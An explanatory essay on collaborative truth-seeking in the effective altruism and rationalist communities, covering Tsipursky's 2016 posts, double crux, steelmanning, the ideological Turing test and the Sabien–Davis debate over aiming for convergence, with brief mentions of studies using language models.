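# Collaborative truth-seeking: treating disagreement as a joint search

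## What is collaborative truth-seeking, and what did the 2016 posts propose?

Collaborative truth-seeking is a way of handling disagreement in which the parties share the aim of finding out what is true and are ready to change their minds. It is a norm in two overlapping communities. People in the effective altruism (EA) movement try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Rationalists, who gather mainly on the website LessWrong, try to form accurate beliefs and correct the biases that get in the way. The writer Gleb Tsipursky (2016) described the norm in *Collaborative Truth-Seeking*, a post on LessWrong. A second version with the same title appeared on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site.

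Suppose two donors, Ruth and Daniel, have $10,000 to give away together. Ruth wants to pay for reading tutors, and Daniel wants to pay for school meals. If they debate, Ruth might start by citing a trial in which tutored children's test scores rose. Daniel answers that the schools in the trial had volunteered, so they were probably better run than most. Ruth points out that Daniel has no trial. Daniel says that hungry children can't learn. After an hour, each has more reasons for their original view, and they split the money evenly because they are tired.

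Now suppose they treat the question as a joint search. Ruth says she is about 80% confident that tutors do more good per dollar. She adds that the trial measured scores only a week after the tutoring ended, and that she used to be a tutor, which may colour her view. Daniel puts the same claim at 40%. They find that they agree on what tutoring achieves by the end of the year but disagree on whether any of it lasts. Ruth would switch to meals if the gains were gone two years later, and Daniel would switch to tutors if they remained. So they look for a follow-up study.

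Ruth's 80% is a credence, which is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. To update is to change a credence in response to evidence or argument. Both communities use these terms constantly, and the terms affect what counts as a good conversation. If belief comes in degrees, a person can become less confident in a view without abandoning it, and a discussion that lowers Ruth's credence from 80% to 65% has achieved something even though she still prefers tutors.

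### The argument and the techniques

Tsipursky argues that people begin debates to find out who is right but, more often than not, end up trying to persuade. He calls this debate mode and admits that in a heated argument he sometimes forgets that he may be the one who is wrong. In the EA Forum version, he also worries that disagreements could split the movement, because effective altruists share a goal but disagree about the means, and many social movements have splintered over disagreements of that size.

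His alternative depends on shared goals and mutual trust, which a debate can do without. With both, people can concentrate on changing their own minds, stay curious, and avoid stirring up emotions that make updating harder, while trusting the others to do the same. Trust also comes first in the procedure. In the donors' example, Ruth won't mention that her trial stopped measuring after a week if she expects Daniel to use it against her.

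Tsipursky lists five ways of building trust and seventeen further techniques for staying in the right frame of mind afterwards. Several involve people disclosing their own doubts and biases. He gives the example that he grew up poor after his family immigrated to the United States when he was ten, which inclines him to care more about poverty than about some other issues. Other techniques help manage emotion. A participant can ask the other person to point out any slide into debating, agree on a safe word for it, or take a break to think and return to the subject later. Tsipursky also recommends diplomatic wording, such as asking what the other person thinks X implies about their argument instead of saying "you're wrong because of X".

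To check understanding, one person paraphrases the other's position back to them. If Daniel says "so you think the gains last into secondary school" and Ruth says no, only that they might, they avoid arguing about a claim she doesn't hold. Other techniques make claims more precise, such as defining terms, replacing an inflammatory word with a description of the thing itself, or saying "80%" instead of "certainly" and explaining the evidence behind the number.

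For bias there is the reversal test, which targets the habit of preferring things as they are. Say the donors already give $1,000 a year to a charity and are discussing a 50% increase, to $1,500. They should also ask how they would feel about a cut. Someone who dislikes both the increase and the cut owes a reason why the present figure happens to be the best one. Tsipursky first gave the cut as 50%. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that the reverse of a 50% increase is a 33% decrease, since a third off $1,500 leads back to $1,000, and he corrected it there, though not on LessWrong. (Not much hangs on this. The test needs a change in the opposite direction, and either number supplies one.)

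The list also includes steelmanning, which means improving an opposing argument and answering its strongest form, and double crux, a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) for finding a belief that both parties' positions depend on. For example, Ruth's and Daniel's positions both depended on whether tutoring gains last.

One piece of advice needs more explanation than Tsipursky gives it. When someone whose perspective you respect hears your evidence and does not update, he says, you should move a little towards their position, because their reaction is evidence that your case is not very convincing. Say Ruth, at 80%, has shown Daniel the trial and Daniel hasn't budged. What she should make of this depends on how much likelier he was to stay put if she is wrong than if she is right. Suppose someone as careful as Daniel would remain unmoved half the time if tutors really were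 the better buy, and 70% of the time if they weren't. Bayes' rule then gives Ruth a new credence of

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.74.

Ruth's estimate drops by about six points. If Daniel never changed his mind, the two likelihoods would be equal and her estimate shouldn't change at all, so the restriction to people one respects matters. But an unconvincing case can still be correct. Ruth may have explained the trial badly, in which case she should explain it again. And if her 80% already allowed for Daniel's disagreement, she would be counting it twice.

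### Did argument evolve for winning?

Tsipursky argues against debate partly by appealing to research on evolution. He writes that the function of debate is to make our own perspective prevail within the tribe, not to discover the truth. The best-known theory along these lines, from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, only partly supports him.

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) hold that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which makes them easy to mislead. A listener who won't take a claim on trust may still accept it if the speaker shows that it follows from what the listener already believes. So speakers need to find arguments for their own side, and listeners need to tell good arguments from bad. If this is right, people should be biased when they produce arguments and fairly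 discerning when they judge other people's.

Tsipursky has the bias in mind, but the discernment is awkward for him, because it implies that a group of biased arguers can do well as long as they disagree. Mercier and Sperber's most striking evidence is the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing, say, A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is the A and the 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people get this right working alone, but in groups the figure reached 80%. Mercier and Sperber report that in the transcripts most participants changed their answer only once somebody had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong, which suggests that they weren't simply deferring to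 the cleverest member.

This weakens the case against debate, though less than it first seems. The Wason task has an answer that people can verify once someone explains it, and no participant's reputation depends on having chosen the 4. The participants plausibly already shared the wish to get the answer right that Tsipursky asks for. Ruth and Daniel's question has no answer that either could demonstrate on the spot. Even on logic problems, groups don't have a consistent advantage. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) had 239 Argentinian undergraduates judge whether syllogisms were valid, either alone or in interacting groups. The groups did better overall, but not significantly better on the invalid syllogisms.

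Another objection is that how reasoning evolved doesn't determine what people can use it for now. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, grants that reasoning may have evolved primarily as argumentation, but holds that it later came to support reflective thought and consequential decisions. If so, an evolutionary story about tribes is rather weak evidence about how well two donors can reason together today, and that applies to Tsipursky's use of the story too.

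The argumentative theory does support Tsipursky on trust. Mercier and Sperber point out that when a highly trusted person contradicts what we believe, we have to revise either our trust or our belief, and revising the belief is often easier. When a stranger contradicts us, we can just reject the claim. The theory also implies that discussion tends to harden opinion in a group whose members already agree, because they give each other new arguments that nobody tries to refute. On this account, sharing goals is fine as long as the members don't already share conclusions. Mercier and Sperber (2019) also remark that people consistently underestimate how efficient the exchange of arguments is, and Tsipursky may be one of those people.

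### Does social sensitivity make groups perform better?

Tsipursky also uses research to justify his attention to feelings. He argues that trust and care for others' emotions raise a group's "social sensitivity", which, along with other attributes, correlates with better group performance. The finding goes back to a 2010 paper by Anita Woolley and colleagues. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews it and the work that followed.

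Woolley's team ran two studies with 192 groups of three to five people. In one, the groups thought up uses for a brick, solved matrix puzzles, reasoned about a moral problem, planned a shopping trip through negotiation and typed out a difficult text against the clock. Groups that were good at one task tended to be good at the others. A single statistical factor, which the team called collective intelligence, accounted for 43–44% of the variance in performance. It correlated at 0.52 with how well a group then played checkers against a computer and at 0.28 with performance on an architectural design task, but at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members shared speaking turns more equally and when their members did well on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which measures social sensitivity by asking people to infer mental states from pictures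 of eyes.

The same team has since confirmed the result several times. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that the eyes test predicts collective intelligence as well online as face to face. In the largest confirmation, a meta-analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups by Riedl and colleagues, the factor again explained 44% of the variance. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, note that all 22 studies were the team's own and that the analysis left out other published work, most of which reached different conclusions.

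That other work weakens the original claim. Credé and Howardson re-analysed data from six studies and found that the factor explained only limited variance in group performance. Barlow and Dennis studied groups that worked by online text and found no dominant factor, and social sensitivity related inconsistently to the tasks. Bates and Gupta found that members' individual intelligence explained much of the difference between groups, and that social sensitivity had no significant relationship with that difference. Rowe and colleagues tested a small sample of 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the data better than one. The eyes test is also a weak measure. According to Blanchard and colleagues, most people without a relevant condition score near the top, and the test partly measures vocabulary. They studied pairs, and their paper's title lists "a pinch" of social sensitivity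 alongside equal parts of ability and confidence.

Even if the original correlation is real, it comes from comparing groups of different people, some of whom read faces better than others. It can't show that the same people become better at settling what is true by confiding their doubts and minding each other's feelings, which is what Tsipursky's argument requires. In the EA Forum version, he lists "figuring out the truth" among the activities that improve, but of the five tasks above, only the matrix puzzles have a single correct answer for a group to work out. He reports no trial of collaborative truth-seeking itself in either version. The case for it in 2016 was plausible advice with some loosely related psychology behind it.

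### Limits and objections

Tsipursky acknowledges that collaborative truth-seeking takes more mental effort than debating, because it goes against the impulse to win. It also usually takes more time, and people slip back into debating without noticing. One EA Forum commenter found it more natural than debating, and Tsipursky replied that the commenter was one of the luckier ones. He recommends it for deeply held beliefs and for subjects that upset the people involved, where he thinks it can be quicker than a long and exhausting argument, but he doesn't want it to replace debate everywhere. He warns that a community that used it for everything might become so attentive to people's sensitivities that it would not discuss important issues candidly. By his own account this would be a loss, since he also cites research on the value of disagreement for deciding wisely and finding the truth.

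The method requires trust, but he reserves it for the subjects on which trust is hardest to establish. A commenter called Diadem gave an example of how much this requirement matters. An oil lobbyist who wants nobody to take global warming seriously still gains from an open, truth-seeking discussion with fellow lobbyists, because it helps to know which of the opponents' arguments are strong. The cooperation depends on a common interest rather than a good cause, so people can seek the truth together in private and still mislead everyone else in public.

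The best objection on LessWrong came from a commenter called caelhasse, who argued for thinking alone. Deep conceptual advances such as relativity can take years of sustained attention, and keeping up with a discussion interrupts it. Discussion also requires words with more or less settled meanings, which a new concept changes. Tsipursky agreed about individual insight but replied that his method is only for people who already disagree and want to know how to proceed. That answers the objection for Ruth and Daniel, but not quite for disagreements that persist because both sides are using a poor concept. In those cases, a careful conversation may just make both people more practised at using it.

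A commenter called Alia1d asked where diplomacy ends and manipulation begins. If someone offers a watered-down version of their view, one they do believe, so that it will seem less alien to the listener, are they collaborating or deceiving? Alia1d compared this to the motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Tsipursky called the question "a tough one" and suggested telling the other person about one's uncertainties and one's wish to avoid setting off difficult emotions, then working out together how to go on. This makes the speaker's intent clear, but the listener may still not learn the speaker's full view. If Ruth believes that school meals are close to useless and tells Daniel only that tutors seem somewhat better, he still hasn't heard the claim he would most want to examine, even if she has told him she wants to be gentle.

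### What became of the phrase

The LessWrong user Zack M. Davis later asked the site what the word "collaborative" adds. Davis reasoned that if two people talk and at least one of them comes away predicting the world better, somebody was seeking the truth, whether or not they were nice about it. One reply was that the difference is common knowledge. Most people in an argument want status or allies, so a sensible listener discounts what they say, but once everyone knows that everyone present cares about the truth, they can take each other's arguments more seriously. Another reply was that "collaborative" only means working together, which helps when people know different things or have different skills, and that two people who argue fiercely are also collaborating if they share the goal of getting at the truth.

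Another answer tied the word to teams that are building something, where "you're wrong because X, but Y might work" is more useful than "you're wrong because X". That standard is hard to meet when someone sees the fault but has no Y to offer. Someone in the thread also objected to softening "you're wrong because of X" into "I don't know, what about X?", because the sentences mean different things and people need both. The objection applies directly to Tsipursky's advice about diplomatic wording, since a question can hide how confident the speaker is, and he wanted people to state their confidence. The answer about common knowledge fits the rest of his post best, because it explains why trust has to come first and leaves people free to be blunt once they have it.

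The term "collaborative truth-seeking" has seen only modest use. Tsipursky posted on LessWrong when the site was much less active than it had been. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015 and recovered only after a relaunch in late 2017. A version for general readers is titled *How To Win Arguments Through Collaborative Truth-Seeking* (Patheos, 2019), although the method is meant for people who have stopped trying to win.

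On the EA Forum, "collaborative truth-seeking" now refers mostly to software. The topic page *Tools for collaborative truth-seeking* lists forecasting sites such as Metaculus, programs such as Guesstimate for building models with uncertain numbers, and shared whiteboards. Many of its newer posts are about language models. These tools help people state a credence or lay out a model, so they address the part of Tsipursky's list about precision but not the parts about trust and emotion. A forum user called brook spent about 55 hours on a project to teach them, with eight posts and eight live sessions. The Excalidraw whiteboard tutorial got 3,400 views on the forum, but total attendance at the live sessions was 16, counting repeat visitors twice.

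On LessWrong, parts of collaborative truth-seeking have lasted longer than the overall concept. In August 2026 the site's tag list showed 143 posts under Disagreement, 45 under Steelmanning and 34 under Double-Crux, but had no tag for collaborative truth-seeking.

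## What do double crux and steelmanning add, and do they work?

Two people who both want to find out the truth may still not know what to talk about next. Ruth and Daniel could trust each other completely and still spend an evening discussing whether the schools in the tutoring trial were typical, even if neither would move any money over the answer. Double crux and steelmanning, both on Tsipursky's list, are procedures meant to help cooperative people make progress. People can cooperate without following any procedure, and they can also go through all the steps while still trying to win.

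### How double crux works

A crux is a belief such that changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the disputed claim. A double crux is a crux for both people, who disagree about whether it is true. Duncan Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, explains why looking for one should help. Someone who is trying to win has a reason to hide what their view rests on, perhaps by listing the real reason among ten others, so the opponent has to guess which one matters. Since people know their own beliefs better than their opponents do, they can save time by telling each other which beliefs to challenge.

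The technique has preconditions, which the LessWrong user Raemon lists in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*. Both people need to accept that they might be the one who is wrong, believe that the question has a true answer, want to know it, and trust that the other person is arguing in good faith. Sabien defends the last of these with a bag of marbles, 70% of them black. If you guess black every time, you are wrong on 30% of draws. If you guess white on a random 30% of draws, because there must be some white ones in there, you are wrong on 42%. So he recommends presuming good faith unless there is clear evidence against it. (This counts mistakes without weighing them. Trusting a dishonest person can cost a lot more than suspecting an honest one.)

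Sabien's usual example is school uniforms. The first step is to find a disagreement. Suppose one parent thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. A difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%, would also count. The second step is to make the claim concrete. The parents settle which school they mean and what they would expect to see there if uniforms worked.

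In the third step, each parent looks for their own cruxes and they compare lists. The first parent thinks that uniforms reduce bullying because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The second thinks that bullies will find something else to pick on, but would support uniforms if they did reduce bullying. So "uniforms reduce bullying" looks like a double crux. In the fourth step, which Sabien calls resonating, the parents check this by each imagining learning that they are wrong about bullying and asking whether they would really switch. If the first parent would still want uniforms because they look smart, bullying was not the crux.

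The fifth step is to repeat the process until the two parents reach something they can look up or test, such as whether reported incidents fell at similar schools after they introduced uniforms. But Sabien counts the exercise as a success earlier, once both people accept the same if-then statements: if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if they don't, schools shouldn't. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this makes the two claims equivalent, so one can hardly explain the other. They are equivalent for these parents, given everything else they believe, but the exercise still helps because counting incidents is easier than settling what schools should do.

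All of this depends on people being able to say what would change their minds. Sabien takes that ability for granted, though he concedes that a pair may check their crux and find that one of them doesn't shift, which suggests that people sometimes get it wrong. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in language models. They had models forecast each of 59 college basketball games several times and identified the factual questions on which those forecasts differed. The cruxes the models named in advance overlapped with those questions less than expected from a random shuffle. Before one game, a model named free-throw shooting as a crux, but its forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. People may be better at this than the models were, and a point on which repeated forecasts vary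 is not quite what Sabien means by a crux.

### Lewis's objections

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, published a critique of double crux in October 2017. His main objection is that on most difficult questions a reasonable person has no crux, because the belief rests on many considerations at once. Suppose you start at even odds that a charity is effective, then find five independent considerations that each double the odds. The odds rise to 32 to 1, a credence of about 97%. If a friend then refutes one of the five, the odds fall to 16 to 1, or about 94%. You would remain nearly as confident whichever one your friend refuted, so none of the five is a crux.

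Double cruxes are even rarer than single ones. If one in five people had a crux on some question, independently of each other, both people in a pair would have one only 4% of the time, and their cruxes would still have to match.

Lewis adds that a crux often matters more to one person's view than to the other's. He had bet money with Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, was doing good research. He expected that losing would substantially change his own view of the institute, but Shulman might lose and still think well of it for other reasons.

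People can also agree on which side a consideration supports but disagree on how strongly. Lewis imagines an atheist who thinks the existence of evil all but rules out God, while Lewis himself thinks it is a good argument that leaves God a real possibility. Both are on the same side of 50%, but they may disagree by more than two people at 49% and 51% do. Sabien's version of double crux allows for differences in confidence, but Lewis doubts that this solves the problem. It is hard to say which belief separates "somewhat confident" from "almost certain", and if any change in credence counts as changing your mind, every consideration becomes a crux.

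In the comments he proposed a way of testing whether the cruxes people name are real. If you would give up B on learning that C is false, you can't consistently think B more probable than C. Take someone who is 90% confident that a tax rise would be bad and whose crux is that it would cause a recession, which they think is 60% likely. In the other 40% of cases they are committed to thinking that the rise isn't bad, so their confidence should be 60% at most. Even if losing the crux would only bring them down to 50%, the ceiling is

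0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Lewis offered 5 to 1 odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people who knew the technique would break his rule. A CFAR staff member replied that they couldn't collect the data just then. That is a pity, since collecting it would have taken only one or two more questions on a form.

His alternative comes from watching very good philosophers disagree. When two of them find that their credences differ a lot, each lists the considerations that weigh most with them. They rank these by how far each one might move somebody, then discuss them in order, moving on when the next one looks more promising. A consideration needn't be decisive or shared to be listed, but it ranks lower if people are stubborn about it. Suppose Ruth would move 40 points if she came to think that feeding a hungry child matters more than any test score, but there is only a 5% chance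 of persuading her of that in an afternoon. The expected shift is 2 points. If Daniel has an even chance of showing her a flaw in the trial that would move her 10 points, the expected shift is 5, so they should start with the trial.

For the same reason, Lewis says, a utilitarian (who judges acts by their consequences) and a deontologist (who judges them by moral rules) seldom try to resolve a disagreement about euthanasia by settling which ethical theory is right. Their theories may be a double crux, but neither person is likely to give up a whole theory over one conversation. The philosophers also know when to stop talking and read a book. Sabien thought this procedure overlapped with double crux by about 85%, while Lewis estimated 25%.

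### How common are cruxes?

Eli Tyre, a contractor who taught double crux for CFAR, agreed that it is hard to use and that cruxes are often lopsided. He said he more often used a one-sided method, in which he tried to understand the other person's intuitions without asking them to do anything in particular. Most of the complete resolutions he could remember were between CFAR staff. But in his experience, disagreements come down to a single consideration more often than people would think.

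He gave the example of believing that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared. You might have many reasons for this, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of them would stop mattering if you learned you were on the moon. The calculation with the five considerations assumed that they were independent. If all five came from the charity's own reports and the reports turned out to be invented, the odds would drop from 32 to 1 back to even. Tyre thinks that in many stubborn disagreements, the two people accept the same evidence but take different background facts for granted, so they disagree about which evidence matters.

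One sign of a double crux is astonishment at what the other person believes. In a real conversation about open borders, one person discovered that the other expected about as many people to move to the United States under open borders as under existing policy. This was a double crux, and they resolved it with published statistics and a rough estimate.

Another commenter argued that everyone has an implicit crux, which is that no decisive argument against their view exists. Someone who knows such an argument can therefore change another person's mind with a fact that person had never considered. Lewis replied that this should rarely happen on questions that divide experts, because the experts on the other side have usually heard the argument already. Someone who thinks they have a decisive argument should find out why those experts aren't convinced.

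Lewis and Tyre were partly describing different kinds of disagreement. Lewis's examples include the existence of God and the right top rate of tax, on which thoughtful people have accumulated reasons for years. Tyre thinks double crux is best for disagreements that come up on the spot between two people with similar goals who are deciding what to do. Ruth and Daniel fit that description, so they may well have a crux even if two philosophers of religion don't.

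Sabien said he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40–70% of disagreements, and still significantly at 25–40%, but would lean towards dropping it at 10–25%. He also suggested that one reason often far outweighs the others, which people have added afterwards, so most people's beliefs aren't the balanced webs that Lewis describes. Lewis found this worrying. If careful thinkers seldom have a crux, finding one may mean you are giving a single consideration too much weight, and two people who agree on a crux may be making the same mistake.

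### Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Looking for a crux requires knowing what the other person thinks. Steelmanning can get in the way, because the improved version of an argument may not be the one they hold. But answering the improved version does protect you from dismissing a conclusion just because the first person you heard defend it argued badly.

Suppose Daniel says that hungry children can't learn. Ruth knows that this is too strong, so she replaces it with a better argument, that free meals bring children to school more often, and answers it by showing that attendance in the district is already high. This is generous but probably a waste of time, because Daniel's actual reason may be that children shouldn't go hungry whether or not it affects their schoolwork. In that case, they disagree about what the money is for, and Ruth has hidden that disagreement from both of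 them by improving his argument.

Rob Bensinger made this case on LessWrong in 2022, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*. He argues that what someone believes is a factual question, and that choosing the most flattering answer makes it harder to get right. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist, who finds it unsatisfying to deal with steelmanned versions of his own arguments because they rarely resemble his views. Bensinger still thinks steelmanning is good for coming up with new ideas, provided you say you are changing the subject. He is more critical of "charity" because people use the word both for being friendly and for interpreting someone accurately. A friendly reading can be inaccurate, since people sometimes mean the less plausible claim.

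He instead recommends the ideological Turing test, in which you try to state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply to Bensinger, explains that the economist Bryan Caplan named it by analogy with Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. The test requires more than the paraphrasing that Tsipursky recommends. Ruth can paraphrase Daniel's last claim correctly without knowing why he believes it, but to pass the test she would have to give his reasons and the weight he puts on them. In both cases Daniel can tell her if she has got him wrong. He can't check a steelman this way, because he may admire the new argument and still not hold it.

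The test is hard to pass. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted writing, cites work by Yeomans in which people often struggled to describe the other side fairly even when they had an incentive to be accurate. But trying to pass it may change people's views even if they fail. In an experiment in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), people who wrote in defence of the side they opposed moved towards it immediately, whether or not a judge found them convincing, though this doesn't show that they were right to move.

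Steelmanning has a use that the ideological Turing test lacks. A commenter under Bensinger's post pointed out that when one philosophy paper attacks another, readers mainly want to know whether the conclusion is correct. If the original argument fails but a similar one works, the critic ought to notice. Ruth should therefore first find out what Daniel thinks and then, if his argument is weak, ask whether a better one would support the same conclusion.

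### Is the attitude doing the work?

Lewis suspected that double crux gets credit for the habits that surround it. Raemon's very long list of the skills it requires includes listening well, noticing when you are defensive, and changing your mind when the evidence is good enough. Two people who can do all that would probably have a good conversation under any procedure. Lewis also complained that when critics attack the search for a shared crux, defenders tend to argue for the value of being collaborative, which nobody had denied.

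CFAR's figures don't settle this. At its workshops, participants paired off after the lesson, chose something they disagreed about, and tried the technique for about 20 minutes with staff available to help. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux, which is within Sabien's top range. But they picked their own topics and judged for themselves what counted, and nobody applied Lewis's test. People who reported finding one rated the value of the conversation 8.08 out of 10, against 7.56 for the rest. The gap was about twice as large between people who had easily found an interesting disagreement (8.14) and those who had struggled to find one (7.08).

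The remaining evidence is mostly impressions. Sabien pointed out that CFAR had taught the technique to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting short courses, and had kept it while dropping others it found less useful. Lewis replied that alternative medicine also has many satisfied customers. Participants had often paid thousands of dollars and enjoyed the company, and the instructors who saw it working had helped to invent it. Reports from elsewhere are mixed. One commenter on Raemon's post twice tried double crux on a practical question and both times ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, although everyone involved was a utilitarian.

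The closest thing to a test of Lewis's suspicion took place at a single workshop. Tyre and a colleague taught half the group double crux, while Sabien talked to the other half about how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what makes them go well. The first half did noticeably better at resolving disagreements later. But Sabien gave no numbers, the halves had different teachers, and, as he acknowledged, nobody had told the second half to turn their disagreements into concrete predictions.

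A LessWrong post on *testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques*, written before the 2020 US election, proposed a trial that would pair strangers who disagreed about questions with definite answers. The pairs would be randomly assigned to three groups of at least 30 people. One group would get no advice, one would be told that they were partners solving a puzzle and should ask each other many questions, and one would learn double crux. Participants would earn more for putting a higher credence on the right answer afterwards. Going from 20% to 50% would move the odds on that answer from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold gain, or two bits of information. Comparing the second and third groups would have answered Lewis directly. The author does not seem to have published any results, and CFAR's handbook still describes double crux as awaiting formal study.

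*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a controlled test, but with AI models in place of people. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which two language models disagreed and one was right. A weaker model read their exchange and judged the answer. The judge was right 62.1% of the time when the two models looked for the crux of their disagreement and could change their answers, compared with 49.2% when they debated from fixed positions and 57.0% when they argued independently.

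Cooperation clearly beat debate, but this is weak evidence that looking for cruxes helps. The debaters weren't allowed to concede, so the comparison changes two things at once, and no group of models cooperated without looking for a crux. The advantage over independent arguments came entirely from one of the two pairs of models, and the other pair did slightly worse. In nearly every case, the cooperating models agreed and the judge accepted their answer, even when it was wrong, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time.

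Tyre's own assessment was fairly close to Lewis's. He wasn't convinced that the full double crux procedure was the best framework, and he thought most of the value came from using parts of it in ordinary conversation, such as making a claim concrete or asking what would change your own mind. Neither habit requires a shared crux. Lewis would call both plain good practice, and they may be all that distinguished the two halves of Sabien's workshop.

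## Does cooperation help people find the truth, or only agree?

Two considerate people could agree on a wrong answer, as Jiang and colleagues' language models did. Duncan Sabien and Zack M. Davis have argued about this on LessWrong since early 2023. Sabien wrote the CFAR chapter on double crux, and Davis doubted that the word "collaborative" adds much to "truth-seeking".

### Sabien's guideline

Sabien wrote the eleven guidelines in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* by listing about a dozen people he thought unusually good at discussing things and noting what they did more often than others. One guideline is to "aim for convergence on truth" and to act as though the other people in the conversation have the same aim.

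He expects people who look for evidence and update on it to end up closer in their views to others who do the same. But he warns against making agreement the goal. He writes that two people who disagree may be tempted to move towards each other, when both should be trying to see more of what is true.

Sabien presumes good faith because misunderstandings and brief lapses are much more common than real bad faith. Someone who responds to every lapse in kind will often make things worse, and will look to the other person like the one who started it. So he recommends giving people two more chances than they seem to deserve. People who really are arguing in bad faith will usually show it soon.

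Some invented numbers show why two might be about right. Say one person in ten in a heated thread is arguing in bad faith, and 80% of that person's comments look dishonest. An honest person who is tired or has misread something writes such a comment 20% of the time. After one bad comment, the probability that its writer is in bad faith is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

After two bad comments it is 64%, and after three it is 88%. (This treats the comments as independent. An honest person in a foul mood may well write three in a row, so 88% is probably too high.)

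### Davis's betting analogy

Davis replied on 1 February 2023 that telling people to aim for convergence is like discouraging them from betting. In a prediction market, people trade Yes shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and No shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. The price of a Yes share is therefore the market's estimate of the event's probability. Suppose Yes shares for rain on Saturday trade at 85 cents, and a trader called Kimber thinks the chance of rain is 80%. A No share costs 15 cents and is worth 20 cents to her, so she expects to make 5 cents on each one. If she had enough money and no fear of risk, she would keep buying No shares until the Yes price fell to 80 cents.

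When the market reaches the right number, it is because traders look for places where it is wrong, not because they try to agree with each other. Davis thinks good discussions work similarly. Most readers of an economic history forum have nothing to add on whether coal caused the Industrial Revolution. Someone who knows that cities near coalfields began to grow faster in 1750 can earn esteem by pointing it out, if nobody else has. On this view, "aim for truth" is good advice, and "for convergence" adds nothing. Presuming that the other person is aiming well is odder still, since you would then have little reason to argue with them.

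He also objects to the language of cooperation and defection. If your roommate won't wash the dishes, you might stop too, because you don't want to do all the work. But if the person you are arguing with reasons badly, you gain nothing by doing the same.

Davis worries that, in practice, people will congratulate one another on being collaborative truth-seekers while shutting out new and correct arguments because the speaker wasn't collaborative or charitable enough. Tsipursky had a similar worry about candour. Davis would rather let critics be wrong in public and have others criticise them in turn.

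### Where discussions differ from markets

The LessWrong user gjm replied to Davis in April 2023 that Kimber disagrees with the market when she starts trading, but her trades move its price towards her estimate. So Davis's "divergence" is the difference before anyone acts, while Sabien means what happens afterwards. As gjm reads him, Sabien wants people to learn and teach, with agreement as a likely result.

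If people argue for esteem, as Davis describes, they also have a reason to cheat. When two people disagree about theoretical physics in front of an audience that knows less than they do, each can do the calculation and report the result whichever way it comes out, or skip it and say something persuasive. If only one of them does the calculation, gjm expects the audience to side with the other, whose argument they can more or less follow. Forum readers can be wrong about who deserves esteem, whereas the rain market pays people according to Saturday's actual weather.

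A betting market also rewards people for hiding information. One commenter pointed out that a trader with a weather model ten times more accurate than anyone else's should keep it secret, and might even praise the worse models. Davis agreed that this was an important difference and that his post hadn't dealt with it properly. This is a serious problem for the analogy because people usually enter a discussion to hear reasons, and a share price doesn't contain any.

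But when another user pressed gjm on what aiming for convergence adds, he said he expected two people who look for the truth together to end up closer to each other than two people who look separately. He conceded that he had no particular expectation about which pair would end up closer to the truth. He also argued that working together helps the other person learn and makes the site a more pleasant place to talk. Those are good reasons to cooperate, but they don't settle whether cooperation helps people find the truth.

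### Should the speaker's manner matter?

Davis says he can judge a counterargument on its merits whether or not the speaker is collaborative. A commenter replied that they lack this skill. When someone seems uncooperative, the commenter finds it harder to judge that person's arguments honestly and to come up with good arguments of their own. Many people are probably like this, so speakers who want to persuade them have a good reason to be polite. But a critic's rudeness is no reason to think the critic is mistaken.

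The dispute itself is an awkward example. Davis had begun a comment on an early draft of the guidelines with "This is insane", and he wasn't allowed to comment under the finished post. Sabien said Davis was attacking a straw man and could not pass the ideological Turing test for the view he was criticising. Davis agreed that he couldn't pass it, but thought critics shouldn't have to pass before replying. Sabien had some grounds for complaint, since Davis's post didn't discuss the warning against converging with each other. Davis later conceded that perhaps he should have acknowledged it.

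Davis and Sabien also disagreed about what Sabien's guideline forbids. Davis imagined someone who openly says that they aren't treating you as a cooperative partner, that your arguments are bad, and that they want to raise their status at your expense. He assumed this would break the guideline. Sabien said it wasn't nice but broke none of the guidelines. If so, the guideline permits more bluntness than its wording suggests, and much of Davis's criticism doesn't apply to it.

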